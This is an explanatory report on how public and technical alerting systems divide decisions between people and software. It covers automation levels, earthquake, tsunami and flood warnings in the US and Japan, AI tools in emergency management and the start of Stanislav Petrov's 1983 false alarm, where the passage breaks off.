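# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop alerting: who decides to send a warning, and when operators lose control

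## How an alert is made and where a person can stand in it

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop alerting are two ways of dividing the work of a safety warning between people and machines. A public warning tells people about a danger, such as a flood, earthquake, tsunami or missile, while they can still do something about it. An alerting system consists of the people, sensors, software and channels that detect the danger, decide whether to warn, and deliver the warning. Official warnings come from an alerting authority, a public body with the legal power to send them in its area. Hospitals, aircraft and power stations have their own alerting systems, which warn a nurse, pilot or operator instead of the public.

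Machines can do most of this work, and systems differ in what they leave for a person to do just before the alert goes out. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each alert before it goes out. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine sends alerts by default, while a person supervises and can stop or correct them. In a fully automatic system, no one can intervene before the alert takes effect. All three lie on the automation spectrum, which runs from a person doing every step to a machine doing every step and which researchers usually divide into levels. People still disagree about where a given alerting system should sit on that spectrum, and about the point at which a person nominally in charge can no longer change what happens.

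### One flood warning, from gauge to cancellation

An invented town lies on a river, 20 kilometres downstream of a water gauge. Flood water takes about three hours to get from the gauge to the town bridge, where the river overflows its banks when it reaches four metres.

The warning begins with sensing. At two in the morning, the river gauge records a rise of 60 centimetres in an hour and transmits the figure automatically. A branch lodged against the sensor can produce a high reading on a quiet river, even if nobody has made a mistake.

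The next step is to interpret the reading, since a high river level does not necessarily endanger the town. Software combines the gauge record with rainfall figures from radar and a model of the river channel. At twenty past two, it forecasts that the river will reach 4.3 metres at the bridge by five o'clock, with a 70 per cent chance of passing four metres. A duty forecaster may compare this forecast with a second gauge or just read it.

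Whoever decides has to turn a 70 per cent probability into a yes or a no. The river model leaves out several facts that affect the answer: it is dark, the road to higher ground crosses the river, and no flood followed last month's warning. The person deciding also chooses what the alert will tell people to do and which streets it will cover.

Sending is the mechanical step, in which software pushes the message to phones inside a drawn boundary, to sirens and to broadcasters. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the message goes to phones in the wrong town.

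The next step is correcting or cancelling the alert. Suppose the second gauge shows at half past three that much less water is coming than the model predicted. The authority can send a follow-up that downgrades or withdraws the warning, but it cannot recall the original message, and some people are already in their cars when the follow-up reaches them.

A person can take part in any of these five steps. The three arrangements differ in how an alert gets from deciding to sending, and the difference is easy to see if the duty forecaster falls asleep. With a human in the loop, the finished alert stays on the screen and is not sent. With a human on the loop, the alert goes out on schedule, whether it is right or wrong. In a fully automatic system, the same alert would have gone out even if the forecaster had been awake.

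An alert that needs a forecaster's approval is not sent if the forecaster does nothing, whereas an automatic alert goes out unless the forecaster stops it. A forecaster who must approve alerts has to form a view about the flood, while one who supervises the software has to notice before a deadline that its output is wrong. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

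### Ten levels, and the two places where control changes hands

The best-known way of dividing the spectrum comes from research on people who control undersea vehicles from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, listed ten ways of splitting a task between the operator and the computer. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reprint the list in *Human control of AI systems* and note that organisations still use it to judge how advanced a machine is. The table below paraphrases the ten levels and applies each to the flood warning.

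| Level | Person and computer | In the flood warning | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The forecaster decides and writes the alert; software transmits it | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 | The computer helps by setting out the options | Software lists "no alert", "be ready" and "leave now" | Human-in-the-loop |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person may ignore | Software marks "leave now" as its recommendation | Human-in-the-loop |
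| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Software drafts one alert; the forecaster sends it or does not | Human-in-the-loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Software sends the alert once the forecaster presses "approve" | Human-in-the-loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in ample time to stop it | Software sends the alert after ten minutes unless the forecaster stops it | Human-on-the-loop: approval has become a veto |
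| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then reports what it did | The alert goes out and a notice appears on the forecaster's screen | Fully automatic: the veto has gone |
| 8 | As at level 7, but the computer reports only if the person asks | The forecaster learns of the alert by opening a log | Fully automatic |
| 9 | As at level 7, but the computer determines what the person should hear | Software filters which alerts appear in the log | Fully automatic |
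| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Software runs the whole service and may report nothing | Fully automatic |

At level 5, the machine sends an alert only if a person approves it. At level 6, the machine sends the alert unless a person stops it within a fixed veto window, here ten minutes. At level 7, the machine sends the alert without giving anyone time to veto it.

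Level 7 needs a qualification when the action is an alert. Unlike a mechanical arm cutting a seabed cable, an alert takes effect only when people act on it, which may be some time after it leaves the server. The operator's control therefore depends on whether a correction can reach people before they act. If a forecaster corrects a wrong flood alert within two minutes, most of the town may not have acted on it yet, so the system is human-on-the-loop in practice even though it offers no veto before sending. With an earthquake alert, people duck under tables within seconds, before any correction can reach them, so the same setting is fully automatic.

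Parasuraman and colleagues reworded the scale in 2000, and many later authors use their version. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists all ten of the newer levels. Most of the changes are small. At level 1 the computer now gives no help at all, whereas in 1978 it carried out the person's orders. At level 10 it acts while "ignoring the human". The change at level 6 matters more for alerting. In the 1978 version the operator heard of the planned action with plenty of time to stop it, but in the 2000 version the operator has only "a restricted time to veto". Ten minutes could be plenty of time for a forecaster who is at the desk with a clear forecast, and a restricted time when four rivers are rising at once. A system's level number therefore doesn't show whether an operator could really use the veto.

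The scale has other weaknesses. Tsamados and colleagues point out that it came without proper guidance for applying it in different settings, and that it has lost credibility even with its originators. Other researchers have complained that it had little empirical support, though experiments have since compared how operators perform at different levels. The scale still works as a vocabulary for describing who can do what, and when.

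### Why one system can sit at several levels at once

A single number is a poor description of the flood office. Its gauges run with no human help, while its decision to warn may rest entirely with one tired forecaster. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by splitting any task into four stages of automation, each of which can be more or less automated than the others:

- information acquisition, or gathering data
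- information analysis, or working out what the data imply
- decision and action selection, or choosing what to do
- action implementation, or doing it

The first four steps of the flood warning match the stages of sensing, interpreting, deciding and sending. Correcting or cancelling an alert repeats all four stages rather than adding a fifth, since a person or system has to obtain new data, determine that the old forecast was wrong, decide to withdraw the alert and send the withdrawal. The stages may be handled quite differently the second time. For example, software that sends an alert in a second may depend on a person to cancel it.

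An example from outside public warning shows how much the level of automation can differ between stages. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, software that picks out unusual behaviour in a client during an executive coaching session. The paper rates REsCUE at level 10 for gathering and analysing information, and at level 1 for choosing and carrying out an action. The software only flags a cue, and the coach works out what it means and perhaps asks the client another question. The paper justifies this split by weighing human performance, the reliability of the automation and the seriousness of the consequences. It leaves interpretation to the coach because coaches interpret people well and software does so unreliably.

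A flood office could have that profile. Gauges and models would run unaided all night, and the forecaster would write and send each warning by hand. Measuring a river every few minutes is repetitive work that suits an instrument, and a person could not do it at fifty sites at once. The decision to wake a town comes up rarely and draws on facts that no gauge records. An office can therefore decide separately for each stage who should do the work.

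In aviation, automation has extended to the later stages of an alert, while the earlier stages have much the same job as before. A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots that the aircraft is flying towards terrain, and the pilots then have to pull up. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* contrasts it with its successor, automatic ground collision avoidance, which also has to detect the approaching ground but takes control if the pilot does not. The paper rates the newer system at level 7.

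The next table puts the flood warning at three points on both scales. The ten-level wording describes decisions better than measurements, so the table lists automation only as high or low for gathering and analysing information.

| Stage | Approval | Veto window | Immediate sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: gauges and radar report unaided | High | High |
| Information analysis | High: the model produces the forecast unaided | High | High |
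| Decision and action selection | Level 5: software proposes an alert and the forecaster says yes or no | Level 6: software selects the alert and the forecaster may object | Level 7: software selects the alert |
| Action implementation | Level 5: software transmits after approval | Level 6: software transmits when ten minutes have passed | Level 7: software transmits at once, then notifies the forecaster |
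| When the alert leaves, if the forecast is ready at 2:20 | Whenever the forecaster approves it, which may be 2:22, 3:00 or never | 2:30, unless the forecaster stops it | 2:20 |

The top half of the table is the same in all three columns. An office that announces it has "automated flood warning" may mean only that top half or the whole right column, and residents couldn't tell which from the announcement.

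### Gates and switches

On the ten-level scale, the move from approval to veto is one step out of nine. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this hides the most important thing about the move, which is that the person's role changes in kind. They propose defining "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" by cause and effect instead of by degree.

By their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person could step in to prevent, change or override it. This person is like a switch that can redirect the process. Whether someone is in the loop for an alert therefore depends on whether the alert could go out without them.

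If the test is applied strictly, a forecaster who approves every alert within a second, without reading it, is still in the loop, because nothing goes out without the click. Baum and Laux say plainly that such a click provides no meaningful oversight. Their categories describe a person's position, and whether the person is useful there depends on preparation, information and authority.

In the opposite case, a supervisor watches a correct alert go out and deliberately leaves it alone, making no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, since the supervisor would have stopped a defective alert, and this readiness is a large part of oversight. A supervisor who does stop an alert becomes necessary for that outcome, and at that moment the role looks the same from outside as an approver's. The roles still differ over the whole run of alerts, because an approver is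 necessary for every alert, while a supervisor is necessary only for the outcomes that the supervisor changes.

The label also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routes, and unable to correct the braking as it happens. A flood office might similarly require approval for "leave now" messages, allow a veto on "be ready" messages, and publish river levels without any check.

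Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than many readers would expect, to cover three kinds of supervisor who act at different times. A synchronous supervisor can act before the output takes effect. An asynchronous supervisor reviews past outputs and adjusts the system for next time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues studied asynchronous supervision by eight university tutors, who reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students but could not change answers the students had already read. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Examples are somebody who adjusts the sensitivity of the car's emergency brakes and the hydrologist who chooses the river level that triggers an alert.

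### What the loop terms mean from here on

*Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) also describes automation as a spectrum, but it defines the loop terms differently, by purpose. Being on the loop means having enough oversight to check and supervise a system, so that its decisions stay "AI-assisted" and not "AI-driven". Being in the loop means taking an active part in the decision, with enough control to detect malfunctions and recover from them. When the system is already running, that second role is close to what Baum and Laux call being on the loop. A forecaster who has a limited time to veto an alert could therefore be in the loop under one paper's definitions and on the loop under the other's.

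Baum and Laux found that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" just as loosely, both for a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition, human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it so vague that it is practically meaningless. They would rather drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems because they think it misleads. "On the loop", they write, usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to, and they think the phrase also leaves it largely unclear who actually controls or oversees what.

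From here on, both terms follow Baum and Laux's causal test, but apply only to a single alert and the time before it takes effect. "Human-in-the-loop" means that the alert cannot go out without a person's approval, however careless. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the alert goes out by default, but a person has a real interval in which to stop it, or to correct it before people act. Every other alert is "fully automatic", even if engineers set the trigger level beforehand and a committee reviews the logs afterwards. Baum and Laux would call those engineers and that committee on the loop, but this report reserves the term for people who can still stop or correct the alert.

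### Four ways an alert can turn out

An alerting system can make two kinds of error. A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist. A missed alert is a failure to warn of a real danger at all, or in time to help.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| An alert goes out | Correct alert | False alert |
| No alert goes out | Missed alert (an alert too late to help also counts) | Correct silence |

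The table sorts alerts by outcome, not by the quality of the judgement behind them. In the flood example, the software gave a 70 per cent chance that the river would pass four metres. If the river stops at 3.9 metres, the alert counts as false, even though a forecaster who sent it on those odds may have done nothing wrong. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about three in ten alerts sent on those odds will be false.

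Moving the trigger to reduce one error increases the other. If the office sends alerts at a 40 per cent chance of flooding instead of 70, it will catch some floods that it would have missed, but it will also wake the town on more nights when the river stays in its banks. Raising the trigger has the opposite effects. Only better sensing or interpreting can reduce one error without increasing the other.

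A person who refuses approval or uses a veto moves a case from the top row of the table to the bottom. This turns a false alert into a correct silence (right-hand column) or a correct alert into a missed one (left-hand column). Neither power can move a case up. If the gauge jams at low water while the river rises, the software drafts no alert for the forecaster to approve or veto. The town then gets a warning only if the forecaster happens to look at the rainfall radar, doubts the gauge, and can start an alert by hand.

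## How much of the decision warning agencies have automated

Warning agencies have fully automated earthquake alerts, including sending them. For most other dangers, a person still decides whether to send an alert, or at least checks the software's output first.

In December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, in northern California, led to both an automated alert and a warning that staff decided to send. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) early warning system for the West Coast, sent roughly five million alerts to phones without human approval. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, people in the places that shook hardest could have had at most 5 to 55 seconds' notice, depending on where they were. Staff at the National Tsunami Warning Center decided to warn millions of people in California and Oregon of a possible tsunami. Dave Snider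 of the centre explained in Sutton and Bertola's podcast episode *Inside the Tsunami Warning System* that staff judge an earthquake against magnitude thresholds and warn out of caution.

### Earthquakes

Earthquake early warning software detects an earthquake only after the fault has started to slip, so its warnings are not predictions. The first waves to spread from the fault are fast and do little damage. The destructive waves travel more slowly, and a phone message can arrive before them.

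*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how ShakeAlert turns sensor readings into a message. One group of programs processes readings from seismometers and satellite positioning stations, and a second group estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. The system then combines those estimates and calculates how hard each area will shake. A "decision module" issues a message if the magnitude and expected shaking meet set criteria. Licensed partners turn the message into phone alerts or automatic actions, such as slowing a train.

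People make their part of the decision in advance, when the USGS and the state emergency agencies set the lowest magnitude and the weakest shaking for which each kind of partner may send an alert. The shaking thresholds use the Modified Mercalli scale, on which 3 is weak, 4 light, 5 moderate and 6 strong.

| Channel | Lowest estimated magnitude | Area that gets the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US government's phone alerts | 5.0 | Expected shaking of 4 or more |
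| MyShake, a phone app | 4.5 | Expected shaking of 3 or more |
| Android "Be Aware", a silent notification | 4.5 | Expected shaking of 3 or more |
| Android "Take Action", a loud alert | 4.5 | Expected shaking of 5 or more |

These limits are a policy choice that the USGS could change. McGuire and colleagues calculate that raising the magnitude threshold to about 5.5 would not hurt performance in large earthquakes.

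The reason for leaving people out of the final step is lack of time. McGuire and colleagues expect someone to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. Delivering the alert also takes time, often less than a second over the internet, 2 to 5 seconds through MyShake, and from 4 seconds to tens of seconds through the government's phone alerts in 2019 tests. A duty seismologist who spent 15 seconds looking at the readings would use up all the warning that some of the worst-shaken places could get.

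Software alone is sometimes too slow as well. After the magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, researchers calculated that only 25 to 30 per cent of the places with strong shaking could have had a usable warning. No recorded site with shaking of intensity 7 or more could have had one, even with instant delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes between October 2019 and September 2023. The software put seven of the missed earthquakes in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of five.

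The USGS can cancel an alert only after it has gone out. It did so in December 2025, KQED reported, when ShakeAlert warned of an earthquake that had not happened.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) also sends its earthquake warnings without a person approving them first. Officers on duty learn of a warning only after it has gone out, which Sekita (関田, 2017), then head of the agency's forecast department, expected would surprise some readers of *防災情報発表に係る人間と計算機の役割* ("The roles of people and computers in issuing disaster information"). If two earthquakes happen far apart at nearly the same moment, the software can mistake them for one large earthquake and send a needless warning. Sekita wrote that a person looking at the data could spot some of these mistakes, but by then the warning would be too late to use. JMA tried to fix the problem with a better algorithm, which it introduced in December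 2016.

Moriwaki (2025), in *地震業務の最前線* ("The front line of earthquake work"), describes the same automatic sending from inside JMA's Osaka office, and how staff keep it reliable. They check the stations daily and take a station out of the warning system before maintenance or when building work keeps setting off its sensor. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory supervision. It can prevent future false alerts but cannot stop one that the software is already sending.

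The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）のキャンセル報を発表した事例について* lists earthquake forecasts that the agency withdrew between 2007 and 2010. Forecasts are a separate category from the warnings that go to the whole public. In five cases from 2008 and 2009, the agency cancelled the forecast 10 to 19 seconds after the first message. Lightning near a single station caused one of these errors. The cancellations came too late for most people who act on an alert, so the system counts as fully automatic.

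Google's Android Earthquake Alerts are the largest system of this kind, and in most countries Google decides when to send them, rather than an alerting authority. The system uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). When a phone lying still detects the first waves, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's server. The server compares signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends either a quiet or a loud alert. By the end of 2023, the system covered 98 countries. In California, Oregon and Washington, Android phones show ShakeAlert's warnings instead.

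In the three earthquakes that Stogaitis describes, the first alert went out 8 to 18 seconds after the earthquake began, and people who felt moderate or stronger shaking had between a few seconds and a minute of warning. Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview with a Google seismologist, describes videos from Venezuela's earthquakes of June 2026 in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The videos are good evidence that the system can work, but they don't show how often it does, because people who got no alert had much less to film. In user feedback quoted in Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, only 36 per cent of people who experienced an earthquake got an alert before the shaking started, while 28 per cent got one during it and 23 per cent afterwards.

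Google can stop the system, but in practice this means switching it off for a whole country. In February 2025, people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received phone alerts about an earthquake at sea. Brazil's National Observatory found no sign of one, as Agência Brasil reported in *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Google then suspended the alerts throughout Brazil, according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*.

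### J-Alert, which automates only the relay

J-Alert, Japan's national instant warning network, automatically delivers messages that begin elsewhere, so it only partly fits its common description as an automatic warning system. *National Instantaneous Warning System (J-Alert)*, a page for residents of Inagi City in western Tokyo, describes the route. Messages come from the Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister, or from the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA). They pass through the national fire agency and start the city's loudspeakers automatically.

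The network therefore automates the last of the four stages, action implementation. The city of Inagi does not decide whether to broadcast an earthquake or missile warning over its loudspeakers. An earthquake warning is automatic from end to end, because software also makes the decision at JMA. A missile warning takes the same route, but how far people control it depends on what happens in the national government before the message enters the network.

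By May 2013, according to the Centre for Public Impact, 99.6 per cent of Japanese municipalities had a J-Alert receiver, but only 78 per cent had the device that passes messages on automatically. In municipalities with only the receiver, a message could presumably wait at the town hall until somebody relayed it.

### Tsunamis

JMA aims to issue any tsunami warning within about three minutes of an earthquake near Japan, and staff check the automatic results within that time. In the routine Moriwaki describes, an alarm sounds in the operations room if the automatic magnitude passes a set value, and staff hurry to their desks. They check the software's readings of when the waves reached each station and how large they were, correct them where necessary, and run the location calculation again by hand. They finish one or two minutes after the earthquake. Teams in Tokyo and Osaka do the same work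 in parallel, compare answers and use the better one.

The software then looks up the matching case among about 100,000 tsunami simulations that JMA ran in advance, and returns a wave height and arrival time for each stretch of coast. According to Sekita, the duty officer checks that nothing in the forecast looks unnatural and issues it. This is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale, except that besides approving the forecast, the officers have also already corrected the figures it is based on.

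The hardest judgement for staff is when to stop correcting their figures. A large earthquake takes longer to break the fault, so its magnitude takes longer to estimate. Staff are therefore least sure of their figures in the earthquakes where a late warning would do the most harm.

A tsunami from the other side of the Pacific allows much more time, from several hours to nearly a day. Sekita writes that staff then usually adjust the computed forecast using measurements from coasts the wave has already reached, and sometimes past cases.

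In the United States, the federal centre sends the first warning, and state and local authorities follow up with instructions that fit the place, according to Sutton and Bertola's episode. The episode also explains that a tsunami warning can reach people far inland because the system uses county and forecast-zone boundaries. Snider would like to use smaller areas.

### Weather, volcanoes and local alerts

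JMA's forecasters decide whether and when to issue ordinary weather warnings. A computer model can predict that torrential rain is likely somewhere in a prefecture on a given night, Sekita writes, but not reliably where or when it will fall. Before deciding, the forecaster uses radar and satellite images to work out how the real storm differs from the modelled one.

Tornadoes leave forecasters less time, and JMA automates more of the decision. Software alone determines whether conditions meet the criteria for a tornado advisory, and the forecaster only checks that the result is reasonable. Sekita does not say whether an unchecked advisory waits for the forecaster, which would put the forecaster in the loop, or goes out anyway, which would put the forecaster on the loop.

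Volcano warnings are the hardest to automate. Instruments can show that a volcano is becoming more active, but Sekita reports that no algorithm can predict an eruption, and there have been too few eruptions to train one. JMA therefore sets criteria for each volcano and issues a warning when the measurements reach them. It cannot set clear criteria for volcanoes that seldom erupt, so its staff also use records from similar volcanoes.

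In the US National Weather Service, forecasters at local offices issue tornado and flash flood warnings. They study radar, rainfall estimates and reports from the ground, decide whether to warn, and draw the area the warning will cover. Once a forecaster issues the warning, software passes it to phones and broadcasters. These forecasters have long sent most of the country's alerts. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reported that by August 2016 the Weather Service had sent about two million, while state and local governments had sent only 387 phone alerts.

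State and local governments send alerts through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A single message entered there can go to phones, radio and television at once. More than 1,600 organizations use the system, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. At each one, an "alert originator", whom FEMA describes as a person at the keyboard, writes and issues the alert. FEMA does not tell that person when to warn, and calls the decision "a matter of local judgment".

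FEMA's Message Design Dashboard helps with the wording of alerts. The originator enters the facts of the emergency, and the software drafts a 90-character message and a 360-character one, using vetted wording for more than 50 hazards. Since April 2025 it has also covered all-clear messages. Originators have usually decided that there is something to warn about before they open the dashboard.

FEMA also requires a monthly proficiency test, and an authority that misses three in a row loses access to the live system until it passes one. The test shows that somebody can still send a message. Because the text is fixed and FEMA does not grade the choice of area, an authority could pass every month without practising the decision to warn.

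More than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to research cited in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). An agency may therefore have only one person who can send an alert, and if that person is asleep, as in the flood example, the alert is delayed.

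### Does the time available explain who decides?

The table puts these systems roughly in order of the time they allow.

| System | Who or what decides | Time available | Who can stop or cancel the alert | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShakeAlert | Software, using thresholds set in advance | Seconds, sometimes close to a minute | USGS, after phones have received it | Fully automatic |
| Japan's earthquake warnings | Software | Seconds | JMA, usually too late to matter | Fully automatic |
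| Android alerts from phone sensors | Google's software | Seconds to a minute or more | Google, by suspending the service | Fully automatic |
| J-Alert missile messages | The national government | Minutes | The national government; the city's relay is automatic | Depends on the sender |
| Japan's tsunami warnings, nearby earthquake | Staff correct the data, software forecasts, an officer approves | About 3 minutes to issue | The officer before sending; JMA afterwards | Human-in-the-loop |
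| US tsunami warnings | Staff, using magnitude thresholds | Minutes to hours | The warning centre | Human-in-the-loop |
| Japan's tornado advisories | Software, with a forecaster's check | Minutes | The forecaster | In or on the loop |
| US tornado and flash flood warnings | A forecaster | Minutes, or hours for some floods | The forecaster's office | Human-in-the-loop |
| Local alerts through FEMA | A local official | Minutes to days | The local authority | Human-in-the-loop |
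| Japan's weather warnings | A forecaster | Often hours | JMA | Human-in-the-loop |
| Japan's tsunami warnings, distant earthquake | Staff, who adjust the computed forecast | Hours to nearly a day | JMA | Human-in-the-loop |

The time available explains the pattern well at the top of the table. When people have only seconds to act, nobody approves the alert. Sekita says earthquake warnings are automated because time is short, and that people are limited to a check for nearby tsunamis and tornadoes for the same reason.

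The two kinds of Japanese tsunami warning are the best evidence that staff do more when they have more time, because the agency and the hazard are the same and the main difference is time. Staff with three minutes determine the earthquake's location and size and then accept or reject the software's forecast, while staff with several hours rework the forecast itself.

Lack of time explains automation less well for tornadoes. Forecasters in Japan and the United States have about equally little time, yet JMA has software judge whether the criteria are met, while the Weather Service has a forecaster judge. The comparison is imperfect because a Japanese advisory means that conditions favour a tornado, while an American warning means that a forecaster thinks one is happening or about to happen.

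Local officials also write alerts by hand when they have very little time, for instance about a gunman or a chemical leak. Often no sensor network could detect the danger. JMA's volcano staff may have days to decide, but they would still have to make the judgement themselves even if they had only minutes, because nobody has an algorithm that can make it for them.

In the Turkish earthquake of April 2025, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, found that people who felt only weak shaking had a median of 56 seconds' warning and as much as 150. In principle, a person could have looked at the data before those distant phones went off. ShakeAlert's designers have used the extra seconds for computing instead. The "Alert Pause" in their latest version keeps the first alert fast near the epicentre and gives the software longer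 to improve its estimate for places farther away.

If an agency has less than about a minute to send a useful alert, it seems to have to let software send it. With more time, the agency can choose, and the choice depends largely on whether sensors and a formula can recognise the danger reliably. Earthquakes leave little time and can be detected reliably, so it is hard to tell how much each factor led agencies to automate. The table is also a small selection, mostly from two countries, and JMA may have changed its tornado and weather procedures since Sekita described them in 2017.

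### How far AI has entered

Most of the automation described so far uses fixed thresholds, physical models and stored simulations. Agencies could now also use AI, especially large language models (the technology behind chatbots), to draft an alert, recommend whether to send one, or send it. The first two uses leave a person in the loop.

Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report that Google's models forecast river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries. Google works with official alert agencies in more than 100 countries to deliver warnings to its users. For earthquakes, Google detects the danger and sends the alert with no agency involved.

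Between December 2025 and March 2026, Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, academic and other organisations. They did this work for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. When asked which functions matter most, emergency officials named public information and warning more often than any other.

Several officials wanted AI to draft, shorten and translate messages, and to automate parts of the alerting process. Others hoped it could compare an emergency plan with incoming reports and point out when the plan called for action, which is a form of recommendation. The most advanced example of automated sending came from a city whose public safety organisations are building AI into their dispatch software to automate "human-approved notifications", which is also level 5.

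The participants' guiding principles include one called "human-in-the-loop", which is looser than the definition used here. It requires AI to support human judgement and officials to stay accountable for decisions based on its output. A county could argue that it followed this principle even if its software sent flood alerts automatically unless someone vetoed them within ten minutes, as long as it held its emergency manager responsible for every alert.

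Many AI tools are available to emergency managers. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study for the research organisation RAND, counted 1,179 products from 717 companies. More than 40 per cent were general tools not designed specifically for emergencies. Most of the products need a continuous internet connection, which may fail in a disaster, and 68 per cent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

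Adoption lags far behind the supply of products. Jensen and colleagues judge that most state and local emergency offices are still in the earliest stages of adoption, and that the larger and richer ones have gone furthest. They worked almost entirely from public information about the products, and they say they did not observe which products offices use.

Staff may also use generative AI more than official adoption suggests. Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants, or their staff, use chatbots through personal accounts and say they enter only public information. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) reports for the news site Grist that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that most experts think its use is probably already widespread.

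Bittle also reports that in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias made landfall, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic made by a chatbot. The manager had asked the chatbot to show where a band of especially strong winds might strike. The graphic was for local partners and was not a phone alert, but AI drafted it and a person decided to publish it, which is how many officials say they want the work divided.

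These studies don't show how many agencies let AI draft or recommend alerts, let alone send them, because none of them surveyed alerting practice as a whole. Greenberg and Anderson heard from 49 people in a country with more than 1,600 alerting authorities, Jensen and colleagues counted products, and Bittle relied on experts and a single error.

Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response from around the world. They found that researchers had done little to verify the algorithms that make decisions, and that the division of work between people and machines was often opaque. But some of the studies were based only on simulations, and the review did not survey the agencies that send warnings.

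## The case for a person deciding before each alert

People who want a human decision before every alert think that whether a warning will help often depends on facts no sensor records, such as the escape road that crosses the river in the flood example. They argue that nobody can list all such facts in advance for a computer.

They also rely on a person to disbelieve the instruments, which often break. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency office, says that about 30 per cent of its seismic stations need maintenance in a given month, for anything from a software update to a severed cable. Software can reject a bad reading only if the reading fails a test that somebody thought to write. A person can consider more generally whether any real event would look like this. For example, a gauge that shows a river rising three metres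 in a minute on a dry night is probably broken.

Someone must also choose what to tell the public. Earthquake alerts give everyone the same advice, to drop, cover and hold on, and following it needlessly does little harm. In a flood or a chemical leak, the right advice may be to leave or to stay indoors, and the wrong choice can kill people. This is one reason to leave the decision to what FEMA calls local judgment. The official who decides can also explain the choice afterwards to the people who acted on it.

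In *Keeping humans in the loop*, emergency managers Kates and Martuscello argue for a partnership in which AI agents process large amounts of data and people supply decision-making, critical thinking and leadership. They want emergency managers to concentrate on work that demands "a trusted human presence", and they compare this to airline passengers still expecting a captain to greet them even though an autopilot does much of the flying. They add that flawed data make AI unreliable and that complex systems fail in unexpected ways, so managers must still be able to do the work by hand. They discuss emergency management in general, and approving each alert is only one way to follow their advice.

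Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, reached a similar conclusion from past nuclear scares. It expects more automation in nuclear command but wants people to keep overseeing it and duty officers to think creatively about the systems they use. It concedes that engineers can program some of an officer's reasoning into the software, but doubts that they can foresee every situation or that a system trained in one environment will work in another. Its main example is a Soviet officer's decision in 1983.

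### Stanislav Petrov's night shift

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radar could give the country's leaders at most about 15 minutes' notice of an American missile attack. That year, the Soviet Union had added satellites that watched American launch sites, to extend the notice to perhaps 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had to validate any warning from the satellites.

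Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system soon reported four more missiles and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Petrov told the BBC that he could not move for a few seconds (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's output, but he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

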